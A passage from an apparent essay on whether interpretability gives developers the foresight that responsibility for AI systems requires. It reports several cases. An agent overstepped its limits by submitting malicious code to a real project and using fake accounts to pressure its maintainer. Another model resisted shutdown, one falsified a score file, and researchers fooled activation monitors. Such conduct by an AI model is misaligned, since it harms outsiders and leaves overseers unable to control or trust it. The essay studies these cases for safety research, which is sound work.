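Premises 2 and 3 are hard to deny. Premise 1 is too strong if it means that she must foresee each effect. As the coin toss suggested, it is enough to know the range of possible effects. An engineer who designs brakes doesn't know which roads people will drive on, but she knows that the brakes may overheat on a long descent. A description of a mechanism can supply this kind of conditional knowledge, about what would happen *if* certain circumstances arose.

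Mechanisms can also show where past behaviour will stop being a guide, as the bracket-counting circuit did for long lists.

These replies weaken the argument without defeating it. Somebody still has to know which circumstances are likely, and she can't learn that by studying the network. Recent work from ARC also depends on this knowledge. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculate a network's average output from its weights without running it on any examples. Their method starts with a statistical description of the inputs and estimates, layer by layer, how the activations will be distributed. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it beat random testing with the same amount of computing, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage grew as the events in question became rarer,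 which is promising for estimating the risk of rare disasters.

However, the networks had random weights, and the researchers had chosen a bell curve for the distribution of inputs. Training may make the calculation much harder. Even if it doesn't, nobody has a comparable formula for the distribution of what the public will type into a chatbot.

### Two hundred steps

Agents make the problem worse, because small errors of prediction add up. Suppose someone can predict each step of an agent's task with 99.5% accuracy, given everything that has happened so far. If her errors are independent, the chance that she predicts all 200 steps correctly is

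0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

So she gets the whole course right only about 37% of the time. For a task of 2,000 steps, her chance is less than one in 20,000. To predict 95% of 200-step courses correctly, she would need about 99.97% accuracy on each step. If she has to forecast the course before the task begins, she must also predict how every website and program will respond.

The 37% depends on two assumptions: that errors are independent and that every step matters. The result changes a great deal without them, even if she still gets 0.5% of steps wrong on average:

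| Assumption | Chance that her forecast is right |
|---|---|
| Errors are independent and every step must be right | 37% |
| All her errors occur in one task in ten, where she gets 5% of steps wrong, and every step must be right | 90% |
| Errors are independent, but only one in 50 changes the type of outcome, which is all she has to predict | 98% |

In the second case, her errors are correlated. Perhaps one task in ten uses an unfamiliar kind of website, and she is almost always wrong about that one and always right about the other nine. This is much better than 37% if she can tell which tasks are unfamiliar, since she can then supervise those more closely. If she can't, she will be as confident about the tasks she gets wrong as she is about the rest. Knowing the mechanism might help her here even if it didn't improve her average accuracy.

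The third case is closest to what responsibility requires. It matters whether an agent pays the wrong person, but usually not whether it opens its emails in the order she expected. At a rate of one in 50, about 20,000 out of a million tasks would still end in a type of outcome that she hadn't predicted for that task, but she could have known that such outcomes would occur and roughly how often. That rate is invented, though, and would be too optimistic for an agent that can delete a company's records in a single step.

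### Findings that fail when the inputs change

We can use a mechanism to tell where a system's past behaviour stops predicting what it will do only if our account of the mechanism remains true in the new conditions, and often it doesn't.

Steering is one example. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) took directions that gave a model's writing a certain style and applied them to two related tasks, writing summaries and writing emails. Their effects changed markedly. Directions for second-person narration and for text divided under headings worked much less well, while one for writing in the style of a tweet became stronger. It may also be hard to tell in advance which directions will work at all. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested whether a direction works better when it separates positive and negative examples more widely. Across 50 behaviours,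 the separation accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in success.

Circuits can fail in the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made 32 variants of four simple tasks, such as recalling which object is in which box. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on other variants of the same task. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than having no circuit. In 43 of 136 pairs, each circuit worked on the other's variant. In 86 pairs only one did, and in 7 neither did. A circuit that Qwen2.5-7B used to recall the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that task but 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

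A circuit can also score well when it combines more than one mechanism. When the researchers mixed arithmetic questions with questions about boxes, the usual method returned a single circuit that scored 0.92 on the arithmetic questions and 0.70 on the box questions. Nearly all of its connections were also in at least one of the circuits found for the separate tasks, so it probably combined two mechanisms. Someone who took it for one mechanism would have little idea which new questions it covered.

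However, a circuit that looks different doesn't always implement a different mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five small models that were copying sequences of common or rare tokens. The circuits had different connections but were largely interchangeable. A core that most of them shared achieved at least 99% of their performance in all but the smallest model. This suggests that some mechanisms are more stable than the diagrams people draw of them. It doesn't account for the failures that Rai and colleagues found, because those circuits stopped working on the new inputs. A developer can find out whether she has identified a stable mechanism only by testing her explanation on inputs unlike those that produced it.

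### Does looking inside improve predictions?

The best evidence that explaining a mechanism helps people foresee what a model will do on changed inputs comes from *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tried to predict whether a model's answers were correct. In one task, the model had to say whether an item's price fell between two limits, and they changed the dollar sign to a lira sign. They already knew roughly which internal values the model used when it answered correctly. To judge a new answer, they copied those values from the run that produced it into runs on other prompts the model had answered correctly. They then checked whether the outputs changed as they should if the model was still using the same method.

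They scored each method by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. On the lira prompts, their method scored 0.86, while the model's own confidence and an ordinary probe both scored about 0.63. Their method did best on eight of ten such changes, and its average score was about 14% higher than that of earlier methods.

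So knowledge of causes can improve prediction where it is most needed. But the method works only when researchers already know the mechanism, and it had no advantage on an ordinary multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. It also requires running the model on the new input first, so people can use it to check answers during use but not to foresee problems before deployment.

In a larger comparison, *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found no benefit from looking inside the model. They collected surprising behaviours from ordinary conversations and had an AI agent find the causes by editing the prompts. For example, one line of code returned whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma-3-27B gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of error in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the code's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error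 appeared in only one of 30, so the names had caused most of the errors.

The researchers turned such experiments into 1,294 claims that a particular edit would change a particular behaviour. They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 how likely each claim was to be true. It always saw the conversation, and in some conditions it could also use a tool for reading Gemma's activations up to five times:

| What the predictor could use | AUROC |
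|---|---|
| The conversation alone | 0.814 |
| Also labelled features from a sparse autoencoder | 0.812 |
| Also a model that answers questions about activations | 0.810 |
| Also a model that describes activations in ordinary language | 0.808 |

GPT-5.5 gained nothing from the tools either, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse with the descriptions, falling from 0.793 to 0.654.

Karvonen and colleagues looked for the reason in the descriptions. These usually mentioned both the thing that the edit would change and the behaviour, but they stated the causal link between the two for only three of the 479 edits that changed the behaviour. The descriptions could also mislead the predictor. In one case, Gemma filled in the name of a streaming channel, "xqc", that the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers,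 so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

The same kinds of tools have helped people find goals that researchers planted in a model. A planted goal tends to show up in the activations as something unrelated to the conversation. When a behaviour arises naturally, the cause is more often a detail in the prompt, which a good reader can find without any tool.

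This study's limits matter for responsibility. The researchers kept only behaviours that a change of prompt could explain, which favours a predictor who reads the prompt. They also excluded methods that alter activations, because using one would come close to running the experiment instead of predicting its result. They did not test circuits, and they accept that the missing causal links might be found there or in the weights. Still, anyone could check the answers to the study's questions. If a tool doesn't help with those, there is little reason yet to trust it on a question such as whether a model secretly recognised a test.

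In a newer comparison, *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) trained monitors to detect when a model had changed its answer to agree with a user or because of an instruction hidden in a tool's output. Some monitors read activations from the computation that produced the answer, while others read only the same model's activations on a reworded or reformatted copy of the conversation. Those with access to the original computation did better in every setting, but by at most 0.014 AUROC over the best alternative. This suggests that most of what the monitors used was in the content of the conversation. However, every monitor read activations, so the study doesn't directly compare looking inside a model with reading the text.

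The advantage was larger when rewording the question changed the model's behaviour. A person reading such a conversation has little chance of predicting what the model will do, so even a modest improvement may be useful.

Internal access also seems to help more when a model hides what it knows. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) compared two detectors on Gemma-2-9B, which had been prompted to deceive. As the false answers became more confident, the score of a detector that used the model's answer probabilities fell from 0.99 to 0.68, while one that read activations stayed near 0.95. This was one model following an instruction to lie, so the result may not apply to a model that deceives for reasons of its own. But it fits the other evidence. Internal access adds little when the cause of a model's behavior is visible in the text, and a concealed goal is the clearest example of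 a cause that isn't visible there.

### Forecasting the effects of further training

Developers also need to foresee how further training will change a model. Fine-tuning, which continues training on a smaller set of examples, can have surprising effects. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code may start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

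Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to predict which questions would receive harmful answers. They recorded the models' activations on each question before fine-tuning and fitted a simple formula to the scores that the answers received afterwards. On questions held back from the fitting, the formula accounted for between 20% and 50% of the variation in scores. It used the activations along 150 randomly chosen directions, and nobody knows what these directions mean, so the researchers could predict some of the variation without being able to say why it occurred.

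*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) also made predictions from the original model's activations. It reports an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ranking. But removing from one fine-tuned model the direction associated with misalignment in another, trained on different data, sometimes made the first model more misaligned.

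Predicting how *often* a behaviour will occur is even harder. In one test in *From Data to Behavior* (2026), a method based on a model's internals predicted that training would produce an unintended behaviour 23.2% of the time, but the actual rate was 63.4%. Methods that searched the training data for keywords or related meanings predicted 0%. A developer who relied on the internals-based prediction would have badly underestimated the problem, but would at least have known to look for it.

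For a small model, she could also run the training and see the result. Fine-tuning a model with 14 billion parameters for this test took 42 minutes on one processor, and the forecast took about seven and a half minutes. The time saved would matter more for a frontier model.

Behaviour alone can sometimes support a forecast. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) fine-tuned models to adopt a persona, such as an unsafe one, on questions about one topic and measured how often it appeared on others. The two rates often followed a simple rule:

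z(other topics) = α + β × z(training topic)

Here *z* is a rate converted to a scale based on the bell curve, on which 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Suppose α is −0.5 and β is 0.8. A persona that appears in 84% of answers on the training topic should then appear in about 62% of answers elsewhere, because its *z* there is −0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.3. People can use this rule without looking inside the model.

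But β changed when the researchers updated only a few layers at a time. For the unsafe persona, it was lower when those layers were deeper in the network. Someone who had fitted the rule to models trained in the usual way would get the wrong answer for these models, and could not have foreseen the error from the earlier results. To avoid it, she would need to know something about where in the network the change had happened, though not how the persona worked.

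### What lies outside the network

Some critics think that better tools won't solve the problem. They argue that some of the behaviour that matters most arises from the interaction between a network and its surroundings, so no one could find its cause by looking only at the network.

Suppose two booksellers use pricing programs. The first always charges 27% more than the second, perhaps because it has better reviews. The second always charges 0.2% less than the first. Each rule fits on one line and seems harmless. But each time both programs update, the prices rise by a factor of 1.27 × 0.998, or about 1.27. After 50 rounds, a $30 book costs about $4 million. Something like this happened on Amazon in 2011, when the price of a book about flies reached more than $23 million.

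A perfect account of either program alone would leave out the spiral, which supports the critics. But anyone who knows *both* rules can predict the spiral with a pocket calculator, so dividing the system into parts works well enough once the analysis includes all of them. The same is true of an agent that writes notes to itself and reads them later. Some of its plan is then in a text file, which researchers can treat as another component.

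Critics also object that the same behaviour can have many different causes inside a network. In 2024, Bailey and colleagues searched for inputs that would make a model produce harmful text while its activations looked harmless. They got past every monitor they tried, including probes and sparse autoencoders. Each time they retrained a monitor on all the attacks so far, a new attack defeated it, through more than 70 rounds. A monitor's error rate therefore depends on who is using the model and how hard they are trying to evade it.

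Self-repair distorts the results of interventions on networks, and experiments on brains have a similar problem. Hu and colleagues describe research on zebra finches in which temporarily silencing one brain region immediately stopped the birds from singing. When researchers permanently destroyed the region, the birds soon recovered. The sudden silencing had disturbed other regions, which made the silenced region look more essential than it was.

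Hu and colleagues recommend looking for what stays the same when the details change. They cite evidence that the general method a model uses for a task can remain fairly constant across training and model size, even when different components carry it out. An explanation of that method might stay accurate after changes that would make a circuit diagram wrong. But it would have to leave out many details, and Bailey's attacks suggest that an attacker would exploit some of them.

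Including everything in the analysis is also hard in practice. A developer can study her own network, but the websites and agents it deals with belong to other people, who may change them without telling her. The first bookseller could know exactly how its program responds to a rival's price and still not know that the rival's program was responding to the first bookseller's price.

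## Mechanisms, or beliefs and goals: the kind of explanation responsibility needs

A bookseller who knows that a rival wants to undercut everyone else and checks their prices every morning can usually guess the rival's next price without seeing its software. People often predict one another this way, without knowing anything about mechanisms, and some philosophers think we can predict machines in the same way. If so, a developer might gain the understanding that responsibility requires by learning what her model wants and believes, and leave its circuits to specialists.

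### Three ways to predict a chess program

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett used a chess-playing computer to distinguish three ways of predicting what something will do.

Someone who takes the *physical stance* starts from the machine's physical state and the laws of physics. In principle she could work out every move from the voltages in the chips, but she would never finish. Someone who takes the *design stance* relies on how the program works. If she knows that it looks six moves ahead, scores each position it could reach and picks the move that leads to the best score, she can very slowly do the same calculation on paper. Someone who takes the *intentional stance* treats the program as a player who wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and expects it to do what a sensible player would. If its queen is under attack and has a safe square, she predicts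 that the queen will move there. This takes her a second, and it works for almost any decent chess program, including one she has never seen.

The neuroscientist David Marr drew a related distinction in *Vision* (1982) between three levels of explanation for systems that process information. At the *computational* level, a chess program solves the problem of finding a good move. At the *algorithmic* level, it represents the board in a certain way and searches positions in a certain order. At the level of *implementation*, it runs on particular chips. The levels are only loosely connected, since a person with pencil and paper could follow the same algorithm.

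Marr's levels roughly match Dennett's stances, but Marr's levels don't involve beliefs. We can describe the problem a cash register solves, adding up prices, without supposing that it wants the right total. Mechanistic interpretability works mostly at the algorithmic level. Features are hypotheses about how a network represents things, and circuits are hypotheses about the steps it follows.

A person responsible for the chess program could usually rely on the intentional stance, but it would fail in some positions. Suppose the program is going to lose its queen whatever it does, but can delay the loss by giving away pawns. Early programs often gave the pawns away one after another, because each sacrifice pushed the loss of the queen past the last move they examined. Programmers called this the horizon effect. A person who expected sensible play would not have predicted this blunder. If she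 knew about the six-move limit, she could have predicted both the blunder and the kind of position that produces it, without knowing anything about the chips.

So she needs to know what the program is trying to do, and any facts about its design that would let her predict when it will fail. The list of those facts is short for a chess program, but nobody knows how long it would be for a frontier model.

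### The case for beliefs and goals

People held each other responsible for thousands of years before anyone knew what a neuron was. A court that tries a man for shooting his neighbour has to establish whether he knew the gun was loaded and whether he meant to fire it, and it can usually do this without a brain scan. People also take responsibility for animals on this basis. A woman who knows that her dog chases cats knows enough to keep it on a lead, and learning how its brain works would not make her a more responsible owner.

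The tracking condition, which requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons, supports the same conclusion. To check it, somebody has to say which considerations would change the system's behaviour, for example that it stops if it learns that a bystander is in danger. A claim like "Feature 12,044 suppresses feature 881" doesn't provide this unless someone explains what the two features have to do with bystanders.

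Explanations in terms of goals are also short enough to hold in mind, and they apply to situations nobody has tested. If a model really has a goal, that goal is relevant to everything the model does, whereas a circuit explains one narrow behaviour.

### The case against

It can be unclear whether a model really has a goal, because its apparent goals can depend on a line in the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to resist being shut down until the researchers told it that shutdown took precedence, and then it always complied. A dog's goal of chasing cats is more stable than this. Defenders of explanations based on goals can reply that people also change their goals with their role, as a barrister does when she argues for a client she dislikes, and that such a model has a more general goal of following instructions. This reply is fair only if the model responds to instructions in an orderly way,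 without small changes in wording producing quite different apparent goals.

The easiest way to learn someone's goals is to ask, but a model's account of itself may be untrue. Claude said it had added two numbers by carrying the 1, when it had used another method. People do this too. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was best. They strongly preferred the pair on the far right, but explained their choice by its quality and never mentioned its position. We cope with this because long experience of people has taught us roughly when to doubt them. We have much less experience of language models, which learn from human writing what a good explanation sounds like, whether or not it is true of them.

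The most serious difficulty with the intentional stance is that it assumes a fairly rational system, while many accidents happen when a system is not behaving rationally. It also doesn't help identify a competent deceiver, because a model that wants to be helpful and a model that wants to seem helpful until it is deployed will behave the same way in every test they recognise.

### The July 2026 incident

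In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave several frontier models a cybersecurity exercise in which they had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and turned off some safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* says that an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

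In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. This suggests an obvious explanation by beliefs and goals: the model wanted to finish the exercise and mistakenly believed that the maintainer was part of it. In August the institute's researchers did not yet know how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional test, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

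Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On a long task, a model periodically summarises its progress and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. They then let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access. Separately, they gave it the same summary and asked whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would harm a real person.

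It took about four additions, on average, before Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Different attributions of belief and goal lead to different predictions about this experiment:

| What the model might want and believe | What should happen as the evidence mounts | What happened |
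|---|---|---|
| It thinks the maintainer is part of the exercise, and it would not harm a real person | It stops attacking | It kept attacking |
| It knows the maintainer is real and cares more about the task | It keeps attacking, with no need to argue that he is simulated | It kept attacking, but often argued that he was simulated |
| Its drive to finish the task distorts what it concludes while working | It keeps attacking, and its mistakes favour carrying on | Both happened |

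Järviniemi and colleagues favour the last of these and call it "motivated reasoning". They compiled 15 kinds of justification that they judged clearly invalid. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, though plenty of human programmers keep such instructions. All the invalid justifications the researchers observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 also gave more of them than less capable Anthropic models did, so a general lack of ability doesn't explain them.

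The evidence has gaps. Across the models tested, between 11% and 57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about possible harm, so in many runs there was no such reasoning to be distorted. Mythos 5 might also have known that the maintainer was real and written its justifications for whoever was monitoring it. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that they rely heavily on the model's own reasoning and answers, which are hard to verify. They also suggest that training Mythos 5 to behave well may have worked better for answering questions than for long, difficult tasks. If so, there may be no single answer to what it believed about the maintainer.

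The incident is a problem for anyone who tries to predict a model's behavior by asking it questions. A developer who described this situation to Mythos 5 and asked whether the attack would be wrong would usually have got the right answer, but she would have learned nothing about what the model was going to do. Five of the other six models in the replays also frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between what the models said and what they did was clear in just three models.

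General impressions of a model's character did not help much either. Before Mythos 5 was released, Anthropic tested its behaviour and judged it roughly comparable to Claude Opus 4.8. But in 100 simulated scenarios that Järviniemi and colleagues built around this kind of attack, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and Opus 4.8 in 8%. Opus 4.8 often ran out of room to continue, so its rate might have been higher in longer tests, but this would have to explain a very large difference.

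Yet the researchers reached a better explanation, still in terms of beliefs and goals. When Mythos 5 did not complete an attack, its reasoning mainly cited a practical obstacle, such as being unable to open an account. Claude Opus 5 mostly reasoned that the attack was out of bounds or harmful. From this, people can predict that Mythos 5 will attack more often where there are fewer obstacles, which is useful to know before connecting it to the internet. The attribution that failed in July had not been tested by experiment.

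### How internal evidence could settle an attribution

*Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) describes the model's conduct as severe overreach and dishonesty. Whether "dishonesty" is the right word depends on what the model believed. The fake accounts were something like a lie if it believed the maintainer was a real person, but something like a move in a game if it believed he was a character in the exercise. Its outputs fit either description, but the states that produced them might differ in the two cases.

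This suggests a middle position, in which people explain a model by its beliefs and goals but test those explanations against evidence from inside the model. Causal abstraction, a method that Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2021, makes this idea precise. A researcher writes a simple causal account of what the network is doing, matches each variable in the account to a part of the network, and checks whether changing that part has the effect the account predicts.

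Suppose an email assistant deletes a message only if the sender is unknown (*s*), the message contains a suspicious link (*l*) and the user has asked it to tidy the inbox (*t*). A researcher suspects that it first forms something like a belief that the message is junk, *J*, and then combines this with the user's request:

J = s and l

delete = J and t

She proceeds as follows:

1. She picks the activation that she thinks stores *J*.
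2. She runs the assistant on a message from a known sender, with a suspicious link, after a request to tidy up. *J* should be false, and the assistant keeps the message.
3. She runs it on a message from an unknown sender, with a suspicious link, but with no request to tidy up. *J* should be true, and the assistant keeps this message too, because nobody has asked it to delete anything.
4. She repeats the run in step 2, but overwrites the activation with its value from step 3. The assistant should now act as if the message were junk *and* the user wanted junk removed, so it should delete it.
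5. She does the same for every other pair of inputs.

This is activation patching, except that the researcher's account must predict the result of every swap. The fourth step is a demanding test because the assistant deleted nothing in either original run.

Another assistant combines the link with the request first (*K* = *l* and *t*) and then checks the sender (delete = *s* and *K*). It treats all eight inputs the same way as the first assistant, so no test of their outputs could distinguish the two. But it has no state that means "this is junk". If the researcher swaps *K* in step 4, believing that it is *J*, she copies over a value of false and the assistant keeps the message, so her account fails.

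However, she has to look at the right swaps. Three yes-or-no inputs give 64 ordered pairs of messages, and her mistaken account of the second assistant predicts 52 of them (81%) correctly, because most swaps lead to no deletion under either account. That score could seem like good evidence for a belief the assistant doesn't have.

She must also keep the mapping simple. Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be mapped to any algorithm if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex. An attribution that fits every network is useless, so causal abstraction needs a limit on how complex the mapping from activations to beliefs can be. Researchers don't agree on what that limit should be.

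### From concepts to propositions

The philosopher David Chalmers argued in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the field should aim to explain AI systems by their *propositional attitudes*. These are attitudes towards propositions, such as believing that a bridge is closed or wanting it to be closed. He thinks they will probably be as central to explaining AI as they are to explaining people. His proposal doesn't require AI systems to have beliefs in the full human sense, only states that play a similar role.

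Active features don't show what a model believes or wants. A model with active features for "bridge" and "closed" might believe that the bridge is closed, want it closed, or be reading a novel in which someone closes it. Nor do features for "dog", "man" and "bite" show who bit whom. For Mythos 5, an explanation would have to establish whether an active feature for "real person" was part of a judgement about the maintainer, and whether that judgement influenced the attack.

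Chalmers's main challenge to the field is *thought logging*, a running record of all the relevant attitudes in a system. An entry for Mythos 5 might give a probability of 0.9 to the proposition that the maintainer is real, and list finishing the exercise as a goal. He finds that each existing method supplies only part of this. A probe can test for a proposition, but only one that somebody has chosen beforehand. Sparse autoencoders find concepts nobody was looking for, but these are mostly single concepts rather than full propositions. A model's written reasoning contains propositions, but it may not be faithful to what the model computes.

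A good thought log would help greatly with responsibility, because a manager or a court could understand it and it would rest on evidence other than the model's own account. But it could leave out some of a system's goals. Dennett tells a story about a programmer who complained that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This was true and useful to anyone playing against the program, but no part of the program explicitly represented that goal. The tendency came from many other rules working together. If Mythos 5's tendency to put its task first arises in the same way, a log of explicit states would not contain it, and the missing entry would not show that the tendency was absent.

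### Words that a model is disposed to say

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a study that comes closer to a thought log. It draws on global workspace theory, which holds that the human brain runs many specialised processes in parallel. According to the theory, information becomes available for reasoning and speech when it enters a small channel that all these processes can read. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that language models contain something that plays a similar role to this channel.

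The researchers found it with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. They start with the activations *h* at some layer and work out how a tiny change in each would alter the activations at the final layer, both at that position in the text and at all later ones. A Jacobian is a table of such rates of change. They compute it for 1,000 prompts and take the average:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

To read a new set of activations, the researchers multiply it by *J* and apply the network's usual last step, which turns final activations into a score for every token. The tokens with the highest scores are the readout. The averaging matters because it picks out what a state disposes the model to say *in general*, so a word can appear in the readout even when the context doesn't call for it.

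Suppose a layer has two activations, and that on average the score for "spider" is 3 times the first plus the second, while the score for "ant" is the first plus 3 times the second. If the activations are (3, 1), "spider" scores 10 and "ant" scores 6. A researcher can swap the two scores by changing the activations to (1, 3). In a real model, which has many more activations, the same operation doesn't change anything unrelated to the two words.

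Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the study, gives an example of this. The researchers had Claude complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" was in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appeared in the readout partway through the network. When they replaced it with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

In another experiment they asked about the capital, language, continent and currency of France. When they swapped "France" for "China" in the same way each time, all four answers changed to the correct ones for China. This is some evidence of a belief-like state, because a belief, unlike a reflex, can be used for many purposes. Someone who believes it is raining will take an umbrella, cancel a picnic and say so if asked.

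These representations hold a few dozen concepts at a time and account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. But in some parts of the network, about a hundred times as many components read from or write to them as do so for ordinary patterns. When the researchers removed these representations, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step problems fell almost to zero.

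The study also bears on whether models' reports about themselves are true. The researchers asked Claude to think of a sport, and "soccer" appeared in the readout before it answered. When they replaced this with "rugby", Claude reported that it had been thinking of rugby. So the report depended on an internal state and wasn't just a plausible story made up afterwards. But Claude is less able to report states outside this small set, which make up more than nine-tenths of the activity. A model may be able to accurately report its steps in solving a puzzle but be wrong about how it does routine arithmetic, much as a person can say what she is planning for dinner but not how she keeps her balance.

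One experiment may help make sense of Mythos 5. While Claude read a Spanish passage, researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its internal state. Claude then said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. Claude relied on different states to answer questions about the language and to write in it. A similar split could let a model correctly judge that an attack is harmful and still carry it out, although the experiment involved no attacks and can't show that this happened in July.

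### How far to trust the readout

Anthropic has used the lens to check explanations of worrying behaviour. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It never blackmailed the executive, but "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readout before it wrote anything. When the researchers suppressed the representations connected with being in a test, it sometimes threatened blackmail. This is causal evidence, beyond the words in the readout, against the flattering explanation that Sonnet 4.5 refrained only because blackmail is wrong.

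Other examples are weaker. In an audit before its release, Claude Opus 4.6 edited a file of scores to make a system look better than it was, and "manipulation" appeared in the readout as the model typed the false values. Anthropic takes this to reveal the model's intentions, but a single word doesn't specify what the model believed or intended. "Manipulation" might be part of a plan to manipulate someone, or of a recognition that the edit was manipulative, and the difference matters to anyone predicting what the model will do next. A swap experiment could help distinguish the two by showing what the model does when "manipulation" is absent.

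The lens also has technical limits, and the researchers call it approximate and incomplete. In its basic form it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the network. A set of activations can also be divided among the words in the vocabulary in more than one way, so anyone who wants to say exactly which words make up a state must first decide, somewhat arbitrarily, how many words to allow. The researchers don't claim that the model has the full architecture that the brain has according to the theory, and they take no position on whether the model has experiences.

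A deeper worry is that the lens looks for states that dispose a model to *say* something, so it could miss a goal that the model is never disposed to put into words. Training can also change what appears in the readout. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Words such as "honest" then appeared in the readout during ordinary tasks, and the model behaved better, although nobody had trained that behaviour directly. Removing those representations largely undid the improvement, which suggests the readout was accurate in this case. But a company that trained its models until the readout looked good could not assume that it was still accurate.

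Anthropic also includes internal evidence in its audits. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores how strongly a given internal state is connected with what the model does. For Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored at least 6 out of 10 for awareness of being tested, meaning the judge connected that awareness to a concrete choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. On the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that these scores give little or no idea of how, or how much, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. This is a good objection, because to foresee what a model will do when it doesn't think it is being tested, a developer needs to know what happens when that belief is absent, as the researchers tried to find out with Sonnet 4.5.

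### Do the two kinds of explanation compete?

The two kinds of explanation probably do not compete for a frontier model. A complete account of the mechanism seems unlikely to make talk of beliefs and goals unnecessary, or a good enough account of the goals to make the mechanism irrelevant. The researcher with the email assistant could not have found *J* by looking at activations alone, because she had to suspect that the assistant sorted messages into junk and the rest before she knew what to look for. She also needed the activations to find out whether she was right, since the assistant's outputs could not have settled it.

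For responsibility, though, explanations by beliefs and goals matter more, because the person who answers for a model needs to foresee kinds of behaviour, and these explanations usually describe them best. She needs evidence about mechanisms when two explanations predict the same results on every test she can run but different behaviour after release, as they do when a model may be concealing something. She also needs it to find the point, like the six-move horizon, where the model stops behaving like a sensible agent with the goals she has ascribed to it. For much of what a model does, careful experiments on its behaviour are enough.

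In some situations, a model may have no stable beliefs or goals. Even this would be worth knowing. Suppose a developer learns that her model's answers about right and wrong don't predict what it does 50 steps into a difficult task. She can't say what the model believes, but she knows that its good answers don't justify leaving it unsupervised.

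## Understanding how a network was trained instead of how it works

The July attack may have happened partly because Mythos 5's training in good behaviour did not carry over well to long tasks. This explains the attack by how the developer trained the model, without describing any circuits, and it could be true whatever the model represented about the maintainer. If explanations like this were good enough, a developer could be responsible for a network whose internal workings nobody can interpret.

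People have managed other things this way. Brewers made good beer for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast is alive. They knew from experience how a warm cellar or a dirty barrel would affect the beer, and a brewer who ignored this could hardly excuse himself by saying he didn't know how fermentation worked.

### The proposal and its premises

Matthias argued that nobody can write the operating manual for a machine that learns. The proposal is to write a manual for the learning instead:

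1. Developers choose a model's training data, its objective and the training method.
2. They can find out how these choices shape what models tend to do.
3. This knowledge lets them foresee what kinds of things their own model will do.
4. Someone who can foresee this has the understanding that responsibility requires, even if the finished network stays opaque.

Premise 4 is fairly secure, because the tracing condition doesn't require knowledge of inner workings. Premise 1 is true but weaker than it seems. At 250 words a minute, a person would need more than 5,000 years to read a trillion tokens without a break, so developers choose most of their data by rules, such as which websites to include. They also leave some things to chance, including the network's starting values. Premises 2 and 3 are more doubtful.

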